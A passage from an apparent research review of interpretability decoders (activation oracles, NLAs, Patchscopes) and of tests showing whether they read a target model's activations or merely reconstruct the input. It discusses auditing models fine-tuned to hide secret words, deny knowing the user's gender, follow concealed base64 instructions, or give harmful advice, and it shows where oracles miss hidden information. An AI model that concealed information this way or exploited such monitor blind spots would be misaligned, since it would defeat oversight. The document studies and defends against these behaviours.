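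Causal bypassing is a smaller problem for decoders than for claims about self-awareness. If an activation pushes a decoder's words toward the right concept, the user learns something about that activation, even without the decoder detecting anything. But a decoder that succeeds with a word-like vector may still be unable to describe a state that no single word captures, such as doubt about one step of a proof.

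Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on concept vectors made by other methods. It detected 64% to 96% of those whose cosine similarity to the original kind was above 0.6, but at most 9% of those below 0.3, so it had learned to recognise a particular family of directions rather than unusual activations in general. A harder test for decoders would use vectors from texts that suggest a concept without naming it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that such vectors are hard to produce in a controlled way, because models may represent different concepts at different positions in the same text.

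Similar doubts may apply to tests on models fine-tuned to have a particular property, such as holding a secret. Jakkli and colleagues cite a suggestion by Minder and colleagues that such tests may work much like steering, because the fine-tuning adds a significant bias vector to the activations. They add that this is consistent with the strong results of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles on such models.

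## Testing decoders on facts that only the target's weights contain

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a target on made-up biographies until it can output the fact that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The target then processes the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", and its activations are passed to a decoder that was not trained on the biographies. Even a perfect reconstruction of the sentence would give the decoder only a name. If the decoder answers "pizza" more often than it would by guessing, the target's altered weights must have added that information to the activations, because it isn't in the prompt.

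The design rules out input reconstruction only if the prompt neither states the answer nor lets the decoder guess it. Researchers often call a prompt "held out" in a weaker sense, meaning only that the decoder never saw it in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets that were held out in this weaker sense, with questions such as whether a sentence is in a given language or whether a headline is about Barack Obama. These tests show whether an oracle can handle new tasks, but an oracle that only recovers the text can pass them.

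### PersonaQA and its variants

Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset to test decoders in this way. It describes 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on these roughly 36,000 texts. In the test, the target's input was only "My name is" followed by a name, and the decoder, which had not been trained on the biographies, had to complete phrases such as "The favorite sport of".

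The dataset has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. The shuffled version redistributes the same attributes at random, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the accuracies for Llama3, including that of an ordinary model that read the name as text.

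| Facts the target learned | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
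| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled, scored against the original answers | LIT | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Invented | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, LIT scored twice as high as the text-only model on country. With Ministral, the scores were 1.00 and 0.03. LIT's score fell to 0.03 when the facts were shuffled (0.01 with Ministral), so it had probably been guessing countries from names. The text-only model could have made the same guesses, but it often refused to answer or exceeded the 20-token limit used in scoring. A decoder can therefore beat a text baseline by a wide margin even when the text is enough to solve the test. Without the shuffled version, LIT's lead would have looked like strong evidence that it had read the target's knowledge.

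Teaching the target the original facts did not measurably help LIT report them. In the second-to-last row of the table, the target had learned non-stereotypical countries, such as France for Aziz, but LIT gave the stereotypical answer, Pakistan in his case, for 94% of the names. When the target had learned the stereotypical facts, LIT gave that answer for 72%. On the other five attributes, LIT also matched the original answers about as often or more often when the target had learned different ones.

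Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder relied on its own world knowledge. That is the simplest explanation, but the answers may also have come from the target. The target is a Llama model too, so it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before the fine-tuning, and training on the biographies may not have erased this association from its activations. In either case, LIT did not output the fact that the target had learned from the biographies.

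Patchscopes did better than the text-only model on shuffled sports and board games, but it again had 32 attempts at each answer. To see how much this helped, the researchers prompted an ordinary Llama3 32 times per question, without any activations, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was correct. Llama3 scored 0.19 on both attributes, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Both methods scored close to zero on food and drink. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success therefore came from repeatedly guessing common answers.

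The zeros on the invented version are weaker evidence than they look. The target had learned these facts fairly well, with accuracy between 0.50 and 0.92 depending on the attribute. But to name the sport correctly, the decoder would have to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. Even if the activation clearly represented this sport, the decoder would have had no way to learn which word went with that representation. The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are ordinary words.

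The activations also may not have contained the relevant facts. The researchers checked the target's knowledge with sentences such as "x is from", but took the activations from "My name is x", which they chose because it had not appeared in training. Retrieving the speaker's favourite board game is unlikely to help a model process an introduction. The target may also retrieve some facts after layer 15, the last layer tested.

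### Giving the decoder the facts

If decoders fail on invented facts because they lack the vocabulary, teaching them the vocabulary should help. To test this, Li and colleagues made a larger invented dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They fine-tuned the target on all 200 people and the decoder on 160, trained the decoder on the LatentQA questions as before, and tested it on the remaining 40 people. The decoder had therefore learned the vocabulary and facts about other invented people, but not the facts in the test.

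They also ran the reverse test. The target was an ordinary Llama3 whose weights contained no facts about the invented world, and the prompts contained names that the decoder had learned. They argue that a faithful decoder should score zero here because the target doesn't contain the facts being tested.

| Attribute | LIT, target knows the facts | LIT, target does not | Patchscopes, target knows the facts | Patchscopes, target does not | Linear probe, target knows the facts |
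|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Both methods scored slightly higher on average when the target's weights did not contain the facts. The two conditions may use different people, so small differences mean little, but these results provide no evidence that facts in the target's weights contributed to the decoders' answers.

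Li and colleagues interpret the scores in the second condition as the decoder reporting facts that it knows and the target doesn't. Guessing is at least as good an explanation. With ten equally common answers, a single guess is right 10% of the time, and the rate is higher if there are fewer answers or if some are more common. Li and colleagues don't report how common each answer was, or how often the decoder would be right if it received another person's activations. Guessing could produce a much higher score for Patchscopes. If it made 32 independent guesses among ten equally common answers, at least one would be right with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Its scores are far lower, presumably because many of its outputs repeat each other or contain no possible answer, but a score of 0.50 is still no evidence of anything beyond guessing.

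If the decoder had recovered the names and recalled the facts it had learned about them, it should also have done much better. Before its training on LatentQA, it could name the right sport for 97% of the people it had learned about, yet LIT scored only 0.26 on sport. Perhaps it couldn't identify the invented names from the activations, or the later training erased what it had learned. The score of 0.45 on food may include some real recall. Either way, the decoder gives specific answers based on its own invented facts when the target's weights contain no answer, which is a serious fault in a tool for reading the target.

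The first condition is just as hard to interpret. The researchers take its scores as evidence that success depends on knowledge the two models share. But the decoder hadn't learned about the 40 people in the test, so shared knowledge could help it only by supplying a list of possible answers. The linear probe did no better than LIT, although the target could name the right sport 97% of the time when prompted. The probe was trained on only 160 people, so its failure doesn't show whether the facts were missing or a perfect decoder could have read them. With 40 people in the test, an accuracy of 0.25 also has a standard error of about 0.07.

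### What activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles and got a more positive result. The original dataset was not public at the time, so they made their own with 100 people and 50,000 biographies and interviews. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. The target again read "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered questions about the person, such as their favourite food.

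For the open-weight models, accuracy was about 14% with the full training mixture, compared with 5% for an untrained model used as the decoder. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, with no clear difference between training mixtures. Many attributes had only three to five people sharing each value, which suggests that a random guess would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would do somewhat better. Even so, 35% is hard to explain by guessing, and some of the correct answers in the 14% probably came from reading the activations.

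A yes-or-no version of the test provides further evidence. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where chance is 50%. With the Llama and Qwen models, the oracles did better on these yes-or-no questions than the targets did. An oracle that had never learned the facts could not have outperformed the target by recovering a name and reasoning from it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that oracles may have access to information that the target uses poorly in some question formats.

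The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. LIT averaged 3.5% on the shuffled facts with Llama3, and the open-weight oracles averaged 14%, so both methods missed most of the facts in the targets' weights. Training data probably explains part of the difference in scores, because an oracle for Qwen3-8B trained only on the LatentQA questions, as LIT is, also did poorly.

How the targets learned the facts may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues put each biography in a chat, as the assistant's reply to the message "Name:" followed by the person's name. Their target therefore learned to respond to a short message containing a name by starting a biography, and "My name is Maria Silva" is similar enough that it may elicit the same facts. Li and colleagues avoided this resemblance. They also fine-tuned a base version of Llama, but their list of training runs suggests that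 they reused a LIT decoder trained on activations from the chat version. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences. Running both decoders on both sets of targets would be the obvious experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that 14% may not be far from the best possible result, since linear probes in the earlier study averaged 25%. This is a poor comparison because those probes chose among ten or fewer invented answers, so their 25% was much closer to chance than 14% is here.

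### Secrets and harmful advice

The same paper tests oracles on target models trained to keep secrets, taken from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025). Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT play Taboo, each with its own secret word. The auditor demands the word, the target withholds it, and the oracle reads the target's activations from the auditor's prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals.

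Other versions of Gemma had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked what gender the model had on file, the oracle answered correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither test's prompt contains any hint of the answer, so recovering the input would not help.

A third test doesn't meet this standard, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The target, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, receives a secret instruction in its prompt, written in base64, a standard, reversible text encoding. It has learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But an oracle that recovered the encoded characters could in principle decode them, so this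 test belongs with those where the answer is in the input.

Prompting can also extract some of these secrets. The best method without access to the model's internals was to have the model continue a message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks. Where such prompting works, the secret isn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense.

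The last test covers tendencies instead of facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. For each, they gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, then subtracted one model's activations from the other's. Because both models received identical text, any difference came from the fine-tuning. The oracle described this difference, and an auditing agent used its descriptions, along with conversations with both models, to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

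The agent averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means it identified the general subject, such as finance. Higher scores required noticing that the advice was unsafe or that something was wrong with the model, though most of these models behaved normally outside their subject. An agent that used an earlier method for reading activation differences also scored about 2, and both did slightly better than an agent that could only talk to the models. Subtraction is a strong control for input reconstruction, because a request for a joke about a barista contains nothing about finance. However, the difference that remains after subtraction comes from fine-tuning and may be unusually easy to read.

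### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues raised this concern in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025). They found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject shifts its activations in a consistent way, even on unrelated text, and often most strongly at the first few tokens. Simple tools can identify the subject from this shift. A decoder's success on such a model may therefore be weak evidence that it would work on models that learned the same thing as one small part of long and varied training.

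This problem differs from input reconstruction, because a decoder that names a Taboo word from such a shift has learned something about the target's weights that the prompt doesn't contain. But, as with steering, the decoder has detected a constant signal, and it might not be able to read a fact that the target retrieves only when the fact is relevant.

Karvonen and colleagues anticipated the objection and mixed ordinary chat data into the fine-tuning. It made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models and 50% for the models that give harmful advice. Enough of the trace survived in the harmful-advice models to be readable, since an earlier method that Minder and colleagues had designed to read these traces matched the oracle there.

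PersonaQA is much less vulnerable to the objection. One model has to give different answers for different names, so a decoder can't infer from a constant shift that Maria Silva likes pizza and Ahmed Hassan likes jollof rice. The open-weight oracles also had their lowest accuracy on this test. We would expect this if oracles can read a permanent trace more easily than a fact retrieved for one prompt, though the tests also differ in their models and in how easy the answers are to guess.

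In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative versions gave hints without saying the word, while strict versions refused attempts to extract it. They trained half of the models only on Taboo conversations and the other half on an equal mix of these and ordinary chat. They then collected activations from the target's replies when it gave a hint, when the user demanded the word, when it wrote prescribed or uninformative text, when it was told to think about the word without revealing it, and when it answered an unrelated request.

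An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 93% of the time when cooperative targets were giving hints. This is the least informative of the five situations for this test, because a hint is text that implies the answer. A decoder that recovered a description of something green that grows on branches could guess "leaf" without any information from the target's weights. The unrelated requests avoid this problem. For cooperative targets trained only on Taboo, the oracle averaged 94% over all five situations. If each situation counts equally, it must have named the word at least roughly 70% of the time on unrelated requests, where the target had no use for it.

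Input reconstruction can't explain these answers, but a persistent trace can. The researchers say that results on unrelated requests show such a trace, not that the target is using the word. Their linear probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly in every situation, but they caution that a probe could have learned to recognise each model instead of its word, because activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data.

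They also looked for the word more directly, by averaging the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations and passing it through the model's own output layer to see which words scored highest. The hidden word ranked very high when cooperative targets gave hints. It was harder to find on unrelated requests and refusals, and for some strict targets it ranked little better than a word chosen at random. Part of the signal therefore seems to depend on whether the target is using the word.

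### Oracles trained on a model with a secret

In all of these tests, the oracle trained on a model without the secret. An auditor may only have the suspect model, and training an oracle on that model's activations might seem to be an advantage. Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. For the cooperative targets trained only on Taboo, recovery of the hidden word depended on whose activations the oracle had trained on:

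| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A target hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A target hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the target that hid "leaf" became worse at reporting "leaf" in particular. When the researchers trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on the "moon" target did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on strict targets, and the oracles differed less from one another, but training on a target that hid the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

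A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could still identify the hidden word with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance. Removing the changes that fine-tuning had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability the most. The oracle seems to receive the information but fail to output it. A decoder's failure to report a fact is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from the activations, even when the same decoder reads other facts well.

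The paper is inconsistent about which model these oracles started from. The main text describes an oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the target, while the appendix describes it as an addition to the original Qwen3-8B. A copy might have inherited the target's tendency not to say the word. The original model had no such tendency, so an oracle built on it must have learned not to report the word during its own training. One plausible reason is that every activation it trained on carried a trace of "leaf", while the correct answers concerned film reviews, web pages and system prompts. Learning to ignore the trace would have improved its answers. If so, an oracle trained on the target would learn to ignore the same permanent signal that makes the secret easy for an outside oracle to read.

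These results complicate Li and colleagues' suggestion that decoders may have to train on the same data as their targets, because the oracle that read the hidden words best was never trained on a model with a secret. The two cases differ, since the PersonaQA decoder had to learn invented words and this oracle only had to report common ones. But a decoder that shares more with its target isn't always better, and its correct answers are harder to attribute to the activations.

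The blind spot also affects a common check on an oracle's answers. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only answers on which most samples agree. On a Taboo task where the oracle received a single activation, its accuracy was 46.6%. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. This check works if an oracle's wrong answers vary between samples. The oracles with blind spots often put high probability on a single wrong word, so their samples could agree on a false answer.

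## Testing decoders on intermediate results that the input does not state

Planting a fact requires fine-tuning the target model, which can leave a permanent and unusually readable trace in its activations. Another approach leaves the target's weights unchanged and tests whether a decoder can report an intermediate result that the target computes on the way to its answer. This result appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the decoder can't copy it from either. But the prompt usually determines the result, so a decoder that recovers the prompt may be able to compute it independently.

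The simplest cases are two-hop questions, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As with Lyon and France, a decoder that outputs "Texas" midway may have read the target's intermediate step or worked it out from the recovered word "Dallas". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude Haiku 3.5 takes this intermediate step. They suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and put one for California in its place, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The features came from a second model trained to imitate Haiku, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself, which is evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step.

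Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier used multi-hop questions in *Patchscopes* to correct the target model's errors. They moved an activation from one step of a question to the place where the model needed it for the next. Success shows that the model can use the first result once it is moved, but not that a decoder can describe a result the model reached unaided.

A decoder is unlikely to have memorised the sums in a particular word problem, as it might have memorised facts about geography, but it can calculate them itself. A target that answers immediately has a single pass through its layers to find the first token of its answer, while a decoder makes another full pass for every token it writes. The decoder can therefore work through a calculation in steps that the target could not take.

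### Competition problems answered without written reasoning

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on 907 math problems, about 600 from US middle-school competitions and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. They used ten problems as examples in the prompt and had the target model answer the others without written reasoning. They also stated each problem five times, which modestly improved accuracy. The target models were Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has a publicly released NLA.

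Each NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. This is a reasonable place to look because most of the relevant computation seems to happen at the last token. The answers changed little when the researchers blocked that token from using activations past the early layers at the positions between the problem and itself.

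Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the median grade was used. They judged whether the description revealed the problem, the target's output, the correct answer, the method, the intermediate values, a line of reasoning that led to the output, and any mistake behind a wrong output. The grades distinguish a number that a reader could pick out with reasonable confidence from one that only appears among other candidates.

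Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so Hu and Greenblatt focus on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. Qwen2.5's descriptions were much worse than Gemma's or Llama's.

| Content of the description | Gemma right (45) | Gemma wrong (78) | Llama right (45) | Llama wrong (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the target's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the target's output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
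| At least hints at reasoning that leads to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

A mention of the right number is weak evidence, because the descriptions often end with a list of possible answers. Comparing each description with the outputs for other problems would show how often such a list contains the right number by chance.

One of the best descriptions concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), the value 14/7 and Gemma's output, 2, along with some wrong numbers such as 1.5. The unsimplified fraction 14/7 appears in neither the problem nor the output, and few other pairs of points would produce it. The fraction also appeared in descriptions from nearby layers, and it still appeared when Hu and Greenblatt changed the examples and stated the problem only once. It is therefore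 unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the activation must have contained information about these particular points.

But the decoder could have produced the fraction by doing the subtraction itself. If it recovers the coordinates, it can compute 9 − (−5) = 14 and 6 − (−1) = 7 as easily as the target can. Hu and Greenblatt note that the descriptions usually restate the problems very poorly, which suggests that at least the intermediate values come from the activations. However, they also point out that a decoder may recover more of the problem than it writes down, since its descriptions are short.

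Other descriptions are harder to attribute to the target. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the NLA produced the standard formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer, 20. A decoder that recovered only the topic could have supplied both itself. Gemma might also have retrieved the answer from memory, along with the formula, without using the formula to compute it. The formula appeared in descriptions from layer 38 and the answer in those from layer 39, so there is no sign that Gemma retrieved the answer long before the formula.

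### Descriptions too imprecise to track a calculation

To describe a calculation, an NLA has to distinguish problems that differ only in their numbers. Hu and Greenblatt checked whether its reconstructions are accurate enough for this by comparing them with a constant vector, the average direction of the activations across all the problems:

error ratio = (mean squared error of the NLA's reconstructions) / (mean squared error of the constant vector)

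A ratio above 1 means that using one constant vector for every problem would come closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions do. Qwen2.5's NLA had a ratio above 1 even at the layer on which it was trained. Some of this error was the same for every problem. According to a reply below the post, correcting for it made the reconstructions better than the constant vector for more than 75% of the problems.

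A harder version used one problem, which asks how many cans of soup a person can buy for $1. The researchers varied the price and used the average over the variants as the constant vector. This time the constant vector beat all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA still detected the differences between variants, Llama's only slightly, and Qwen2.5's apparently not at all.

An NLA can track a difference smaller than its average error, so these results don't prove that the descriptions miss the calculation. But the accuracy of the reconstructions doesn't show that the descriptions capture it. Reconstructions more accurate than is possible without knowing the price would show that the descriptions convey the price in some form, and none of these NLAs is that accurate. Their descriptions of the original soup problem, in which cans cost 24 cents, were imprecise. Gemma's NLA described dividing a dollar by 25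 cents, and Llama's described dividing 166 by 4.

Hu and Greenblatt suggest that improving reconstruction alone might make such descriptions more useful, but later evidence is less encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on 4,913 problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, which Qwen again had to answer immediately. Performance rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with ones that contribute more to reconstruction. The objective also permits an NLA to repeat the text that produced the activation.

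The scoring also does not rule out input reconstruction. A judge saw the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether a description mentioned a plausible method, such as a formula relating the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. A problem counted as a success if at least one of five sampled descriptions did so. A decoder that recovered the type of problem could name a plausible method without any information about the one Qwen used.

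### An oracle that solved problems its target got wrong

Hu and Greenblatt also tested a released activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations over the problem's text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, seemingly just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a decoder recovers a problem and solves it. If the oracle had been describing the target's calculation, its solutions should have led to the target's wrong answers. Qwen might have solved the problem internally and then output something else, but this is unlikely to have happened so often. NLA descriptions at these positions contained barely any reasoning, whereas the oracle could write its solution one step at a time.

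The researchers then had Qwen write a long run of x's before its answer and gave the oracle only the activations over the x's, not those over the problem. When asked what Qwen was computing, the oracle sometimes gave an excellent account. For example, when the problem was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, the oracle described pairing eight people into four couples, gave the correct formula 8!/(2⁴ × 4!), and arrived at Qwen's answer, 105.

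The oracle was equally fluent when it described problems that Qwen hadn't been given. In one of Qwen's problems, 128 students form teams of at most eight, and Qwen correctly answered 16. The oracle instead divided 32 people into groups of eight and got four. For the soup problem, it calculated how many 25-cent pieces make a dollar, which has the same answer as the original problem. An exact match with Qwen's answer is therefore weak evidence that Qwen did the calculation the oracle describes.

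The invented solutions also misled some graders, who gave the solution with 32 people the highest grade for coherence, apparently without reasoning about it first. Some grades were unreliable even when graders did reason. Individual graders of Gemma's descriptions agreed nearly perfectly on grades for the target's output but much less on grades for intermediate values and mistakes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

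### Why wrong answers are more informative

When a target model makes a mistake, its answer can differ from a capable decoder's without any fine-tuning. A decoder that reads the target's computation should give the target's wrong answer, while one that recovers the problem and solves it correctly should give the right answer.

The test has three limitations. A decoder copied from the target may make the same mistake as the target when it solves the problem it has recovered from the activation. If the activation contains the coming output, a decoder can also work backwards from that output and invent an error that would produce it. And the target may have guessed, in which case there is no error for the decoder to report.

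These are four of the problems that Gemma got wrong:

| Problem | Right answer | Gemma's output | Relevant content of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order | 4 | 10 | The number of ways to choose 3 from 5 |
| Least n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite | 6 | 561 | Pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers |
| Smallest sum shared by two sets of 15 positive integers with no integer in common | 233 | 120 | The sum of the first 15 integers is 120 |
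| Remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4 | 3 | 2 | The remainders repeat every 6 terms |

The first three descriptions seem to reveal Gemma's mistakes. There are only four prime digits (2, 3, 5 and 7), but choosing 3 from 5 gives Gemma's answer of 10. The number 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes. In the third problem, Gemma apparently found the smallest sum for one set and ignored the other. The Fibonacci description contains a correct step that leads to 3, not to Gemma's answer, as we would expect if the decoder were solving the problem itself. But Gemma may instead have recalled the correct fact and then misapplied it.

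Descriptions very rarely revealed a mistake. On the 123 easiest problems, 6% of the descriptions of Gemma's wrong answers hinted at a possible mistake, compared with 3% for Llama, and none gave reasonable confidence that the mistake explained the output. Over the full set, Gemma gave 763 wrong answers, and only two descriptions gave that confidence. One was the Carmichael case, and the other concerned the largest integer x for which (12 − x) ÷ 3x is a non-negative integer.

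On the easiest problems, when the target model answered wrongly, the descriptions contained the right answer 24% of the time for Gemma and 10% for Llama. The decoder may have solved the problem itself, or the target's later layers may have replaced a correct intermediate answer with a wrong one. In a tentative test with little data, linear probes on Gemma's last layer correctly predicted the first token of its output about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always predicting "1", which was right 35% of the time. If Gemma has not yet computed its output at that layer, a decoder that states the output may be finishing the calculation itself.

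Right and wrong answers also differ in how easy they are to predict, so Hu and Greenblatt looked only at descriptions from which a reader could tell Gemma's output. Among these, 90% of the descriptions for right answers at least hinted at reasoning, and 27% were reasonably coherent. For wrong answers, the figures were about half and one in 26. Hu and Greenblatt consider this consistent with a decoder that recovers the problem and the output and then makes up the steps in between, since a route to a correct answer is easier to invent. It could equally mean that Gemma reasons more coherently on the problems it gets right.

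### Guessing the error without the description

Even if an NLA named the target's actual error, this would be weak evidence that it read the error from the activation if the error were easy to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the Carmichael mistake without seeing the NLA's description. When Hu and Greenblatt gave Gemma the problem and its wrong output and asked it to imitate an NLA, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts. Both models had an advantage over the NLA because they saw 561 in the output text, and that number is a strong clue. But an activation taken just before the answer may contain the same clue.

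They also asked Opus to guess each of Gemma's errors twice, once with the description and once without. In 61% of cases, all three judges rated the two guesses as definitely the same. For most errors, the description either added nothing to what Opus could already infer or was too incoherent to change its guess. When the guesses differed, the description did not necessarily improve the guess.

A causal test could provide stronger evidence. If a description accurately states the target's error, correcting the description should lead the target to the right answer. Hu and Greenblatt edited the Carmichael description so that it concerned powers of two, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Gemma's activation. Gemma's answer changed from 561 to 6.

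A control with vectors from other problems undercuts this apparent confirmation. Across 65 promising cases, the vector from a problem's own edited description corrected 11 answers, and a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. The vectors generally didn't point in similar directions, so they don't seem to encode a shared general instruction to avoid mistakes. Almost any disturbance may be enough to change an answer that is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and on easy problems the next most likely answer is often right. With Llama, edits to the ten best candidates sometimes changed the output but never corrected it.

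### Predicting numbers and interrupted answers

For competition problems, graders must judge which intermediate steps are plausible, because nobody knows exactly what the target computed. Asking the decoder to predict the target's next output avoids this difficulty. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems without letting it reason in writing, and asked an activation oracle to predict the answer. The oracle received activations either from the full prompt or from only the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369.

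These failures show neither reading nor successful reconstruction. An oracle that had recovered a simple sum could at least have tried to solve it. The failures may partly reflect a bias toward common numbers, and Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right number could have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, which they didn't test rigorously. In their sycophancy experiment, the oracle also had to predict from the tokens just before the reply whether Qwen would choose A or B. Its AUC was 0.55, close to chance, even though it had only two options to choose between rather than many numbers.

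The wording of the question may partly explain why Hu and Greenblatt's oracle was more successful. They found that "What is the model computing? Show each step." worked far better than very similar questions. That wording also prompted the oracle to write out a solution, which makes its good performance harder to attribute to the activations.

AObench, from Bauer and colleagues, includes a related task in which the oracle has to predict what answer the target would give if forced to respond partway through reasoning about a multiple-choice question. The experimenter can find the label by interrupting the target and making it answer, so no judge has to infer it. The label can differ from both the right answer and the target's eventual choice.

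A decoder that is a copy of the target model could still reconstruct the partial reasoning and answer from it. The most useful items would be ones where the target gives a wrong answer when interrupted and another model, shown the same partial reasoning, predicts a different answer. The score over all items mixes these with items where the partial reasoning already makes the answer obvious.

An experimenter could also build problems whose internal content is known. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does something similar with stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a fixed template. The true content of each activation is known exactly, without a judge, but it is information from the text, not a calculated result. To test calculated results, an experimenter could fine-tune the target model to add a secret constant partway through a sum. The constant would play the same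 role as the secret bit k in the earlier XOR example.

### Attributes and influences

Bazzani and Mossing tested three non-numerical intermediate results that a model might infer while predicting text: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the document itself.

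This is a better result than a tie with a text-only copy, because the descriptions gave Qwen something it did not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The NLA may have made the inference itself, since its early training used summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading the text. That training could have taught it to draw conclusions that Qwen doesn't normally state.

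Bazzani and Mossing also test whether the NLA can reveal if a misleading hint caused Qwen's wrong answer. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with an incorrect option marked. In some cases it answers correctly once the mark is removed, and in others it gives the same wrong answer either way. The NLA describes the activation at the last mark, and a judge uses the description to decide which kind of case it is. Recovering the mark doesn't distinguish the two, because it is present in both. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes to the training method did not help. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark.

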